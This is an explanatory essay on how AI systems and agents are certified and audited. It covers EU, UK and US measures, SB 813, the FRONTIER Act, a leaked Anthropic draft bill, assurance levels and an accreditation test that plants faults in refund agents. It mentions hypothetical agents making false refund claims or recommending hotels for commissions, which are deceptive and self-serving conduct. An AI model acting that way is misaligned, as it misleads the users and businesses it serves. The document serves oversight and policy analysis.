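The EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it has postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

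For most of the listed uses, the developer checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside certifier, called a notified body, is needed mainly for some biometric systems, and even then the developer can do the assessment itself if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI in a medical device goes through the medical-device procedure, which often involves a notified body. The developer usually chooses and pays the notified body.

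The CE mark on a hiring agent will therefore usually mean that its developer has declared that the agent complies with the Act, without an outside test. The declaration still has some value, because authorities can punish a false one. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which suits products that change as often as agents do.

The UK has started with the assessors. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning outside checks on whether AI systems work as claimed. The government planned to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance professionals, which could later support professional certification, and to work out what information assessors need from the companies they examine. The roadmap also included an £11 million innovation fund. These measures could eventually produce better assessors,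 but assessors will also need valid tests.

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The standards are voluntary, and the initiative doesn't certify agents or accredit raters. The identity research would help a shop confirm which company's agent placed an order, but an agent with a verified identity can still make a false refund claim.

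### Proposals for independent verifiers

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state's attorney general approve private verifiers for AI. A developer that chose to have one certify its model would get some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. In one version of the bill, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Similar bills have followed in other states.

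The legal protection gives developers a reason to get certified, but it also makes a certificate that is easy to get more valuable. If certification saves a developer $200,000 a year in expected legal costs, a lenient verifier can charge a high price for it. SB 813 counters this by letting the attorney general withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it certified causes significant harm, or if the verifier ignores its own plan, loses its independence or uses methods that the technology has made outdated.

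The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same basic design at federal level, but it gives the legal protection to the verifier. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophes involving a model it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. This immunity rules out almost all lawsuits for carelessness, so a careless verifier would mainly risk its licence and reputation.

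The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched publicly in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with limited access, roughly the best that outside evaluators do now. Level 4 involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

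Raters of agents could adopt the same idea by publishing an assurance level next to each score. A refund agent might get a 90 both from a rater that only sent it test messages and from one that also inspected payment logs and made unannounced checks. The second score deserves more trust, but today the two would look the same on a sales page.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing nonprofit, is exploring a trustmark for "loyal" agents, which would put the consumer's interests first. Its paper *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop held with the GliaNet Alliance, which promotes a pledge for companies to act as fiduciaries. Participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent must only avoid harming the consumer or must actively advance the consumer's interests. A shopping agent that recommends a decent hotel because the hotel pays it a commission might meet the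 first standard but not the second. Participants also discussed whether the trustmark should have three tiers or be a simple yes or no.

Consumer Reports hasn't settled who would run the scheme. It could run it itself, help found a professional association, or start a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental practices. The choice affects who pays. Consumer Reports built its reputation by buying the products it tests and refusing advertising, and it could test a public shopping agent the same way, without the developer's permission. If it charged developers for the trustmark, it would have the same issuer-pays model as TRUSTe.

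| Proposal | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Access | How a verifier loses its licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer | Presumably the developer | Depends on the verifier's approved plan | The attorney general can withdraw approval |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Not specified; presumably the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Commerce Department must revoke it on any of six grounds |
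| Leaked Anthropic draft | The developer | The developer can pay if the amount doesn't depend on the result | Models and company practices | It doesn't need one |
| AVERI's levels | Not fixed by the levels | Not fixed by the levels | Increases with the level | No licence involved |
| "Loyal agent" trustmark | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### The dispute in Congress over licences

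The leaked draft in the table is a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The main competing bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July.

Neither bill is about companies like Mnemom or Collibra. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would assess only developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A startup that builds refund agents would be far below both thresholds. But the debate over these bills is the most detailed public discussion of whether a private evaluator should need a licence, which is also the main question for raters of agents.

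To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, staff and subcontractors. It would then judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it learned that an earlier finding was no longer valid, it would have to report that within seven days. The developer would publish a redacted version of each regular report.

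The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence for any of these reasons:

- Its plan was materially misleading.
- It failed to follow the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- It lost its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it had verified fell short of the required safety, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.
- Its methods became obsolete.
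- It broke its duties under the act.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators could take payment from developers as long as it didn't depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify their own fitness, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

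The draft is also vaguer than Anthropic's public position. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for at least one "qualified independent evaluator" for each frontier developer. If an evaluator certifies itself, nobody else has checked whether it is qualified.

The two bills are closer on payment than the dispute suggests. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. These auditors would need expertise but no licence, and the developer could pay them if the fee didn't depend on the findings. The act requires a licence only for the harder job of deciding whether the safety measures are adequate. This distinction is sensible because a false finding about whether a developer followed its framework is easier to expose than one about whether its safety measures are adequate.

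Supporters of licensing argue that it lets the government remove bad verifiers without prescribing every test. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the act for licensing several competing verifiers, letting them improve their methods, and letting the government revoke their licences when their work "does not hold up in the field".

The best case against licensing verifiers is that it gives the government too much control over who does the checking. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year to hire a verifier, but the year starts only when the department licenses the first one that can take a client. Writing the rules could take up to 180 days, so the first deadline could easily be 18 months after the bill became law. If the department never issued a licence, developers would never have to hire a verifier. An administration could also threaten the licence of a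 verifier whose findings it disliked. Self-registration avoids these problems and lets evaluators start sooner.

Anthropic hasn't used this argument to defend the missing licence, but it has raised the risk of abuse to defend another part of the draft. Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, while under the FRONTIER Act it could issue an emergency order itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz replies that the evaluator picked by the developer is probably the government's only view inside the company, so a weak evaluator would leave it with little evidence for the court.

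Cimino says the draft translates some of Anthropic's ideas into legal language and was shared with a small number of congressional offices, and he accepts that parts of it need improvement. He says Anthropic will revise the section that overrides state laws to make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Letting states license evaluators would answer part of Bullock's objection.

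In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation, along with evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. In a later passage, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

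The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements for independent verification of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A state law like SB 813 could probably still cover smaller risks, such as an agent that leaks customer records.

The act has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still in committee in September. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

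### Accrediting raters without an agreed measure

An accreditation body can check a helmet certifier against an agreed method for measuring a blow to the head. Agent raters have no agreed method for measuring trustworthiness, so Collibra's formula can give full marks to an unmonitored agent that Mnemom would leave unrated. Accrediting both companies could make their scores look more scientific without making either more valid.

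An accreditation body can test whether a rater finds faults without first defining trust. It could take a working refund agent and make 20 versions, each with one planted fault, such as skipping the identity check or refunding more than the customer paid. It would mix these with 20 sound versions, to expose any rater that flags everything, and ask the rater to find the faulty ones. If the pass mark were 16 of the 20 faults, a rater that catches 90% of such faults would pass about 96% of the time, and one that catches 60% would pass about 5% of the time.

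The Pitstop would miss any planted fault that didn't change the agent's settings. The Singapore coffee brand's quality gate missed most recurring problems, so it would almost certainly fail the test too. A rater could pass and still miss a new kind of fault, so accreditation should cover only the kinds tested. A certificate might read "accredited to detect wrong refunds and skipped identity checks", which is less impressive than a general trust score but much easier to believe.

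### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Bullock's objection also applies to licensed verifiers, because a licence sets a minimum standard and verifiers can still compete by doing no more than it requires. Certification didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their verifiers. A rule that payment can't depend on the result doesn't solve this, since a developer can still hire a different verifier the next year.

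The market for verifying frontier developers would also be very small. If three verifiers shared five clients, a verifier with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income by losing one. Enforcement would be slow too. Five developers with two reports each per year would mean ten reports a year. If one in ten were too lenient and the government discovered a fifth of those, it would find one bad report every five years on average.

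Supporters can reply that the act gives the Commerce Department other tools. The department's rules on conflicts of interest and funding could limit how much a verifier depends on one client. It can order extra assessments at any time to confirm a verifier's findings, and it could have a rival verifier carry them out. The act also requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. These tools would work better if the department also assigned verifiers to developers, which would remove most of the reward for leniency.

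The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private market. It also warns that a government evaluator needs enough staff to keep up with every new model. In the framework it reviews, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so a staff shortage would weaken the whole system.

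There are too many agents for the government to test them all, but with so many scores, repeating a small share of the tests would soon identify a rater that regularly inflated them. If raters issued 10,000 agent scores a year and one in ten was badly inflated, an accreditation body that repeated 1% of the tests would run 100 and expect to find about ten inflated scores. A large marketplace or insurer could run the same checks without waiting for Congress.

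### Keeping the rules current

A rule that names a specific test can go out of date within months, because developers can train their models for the test and new agents fail in new ways. This is a serious weakness of Anthropic's draft, which would override some state laws without letting the Commerce Department update standards for evaluators. Hashim quotes AVERI's Nat Purser, who argues that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to "evolve in time".

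King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees flexibility as one of the FRONTIER Act's main strengths, because the Act would license verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their methods, and the department would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. It would also have to review its minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks every year.

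However, flexible methods make results harder to compare. If a rater gives an agent 85 this year and 90 next year with a new test, a buyer can't tell whether the agent improved or the test got easier. The rater could check by running both tests on the same agents in the year it switches. If those agents average 85 on the old test and 91 on the new one, the first agent's rise from 85 to 90 is no sign of improvement.
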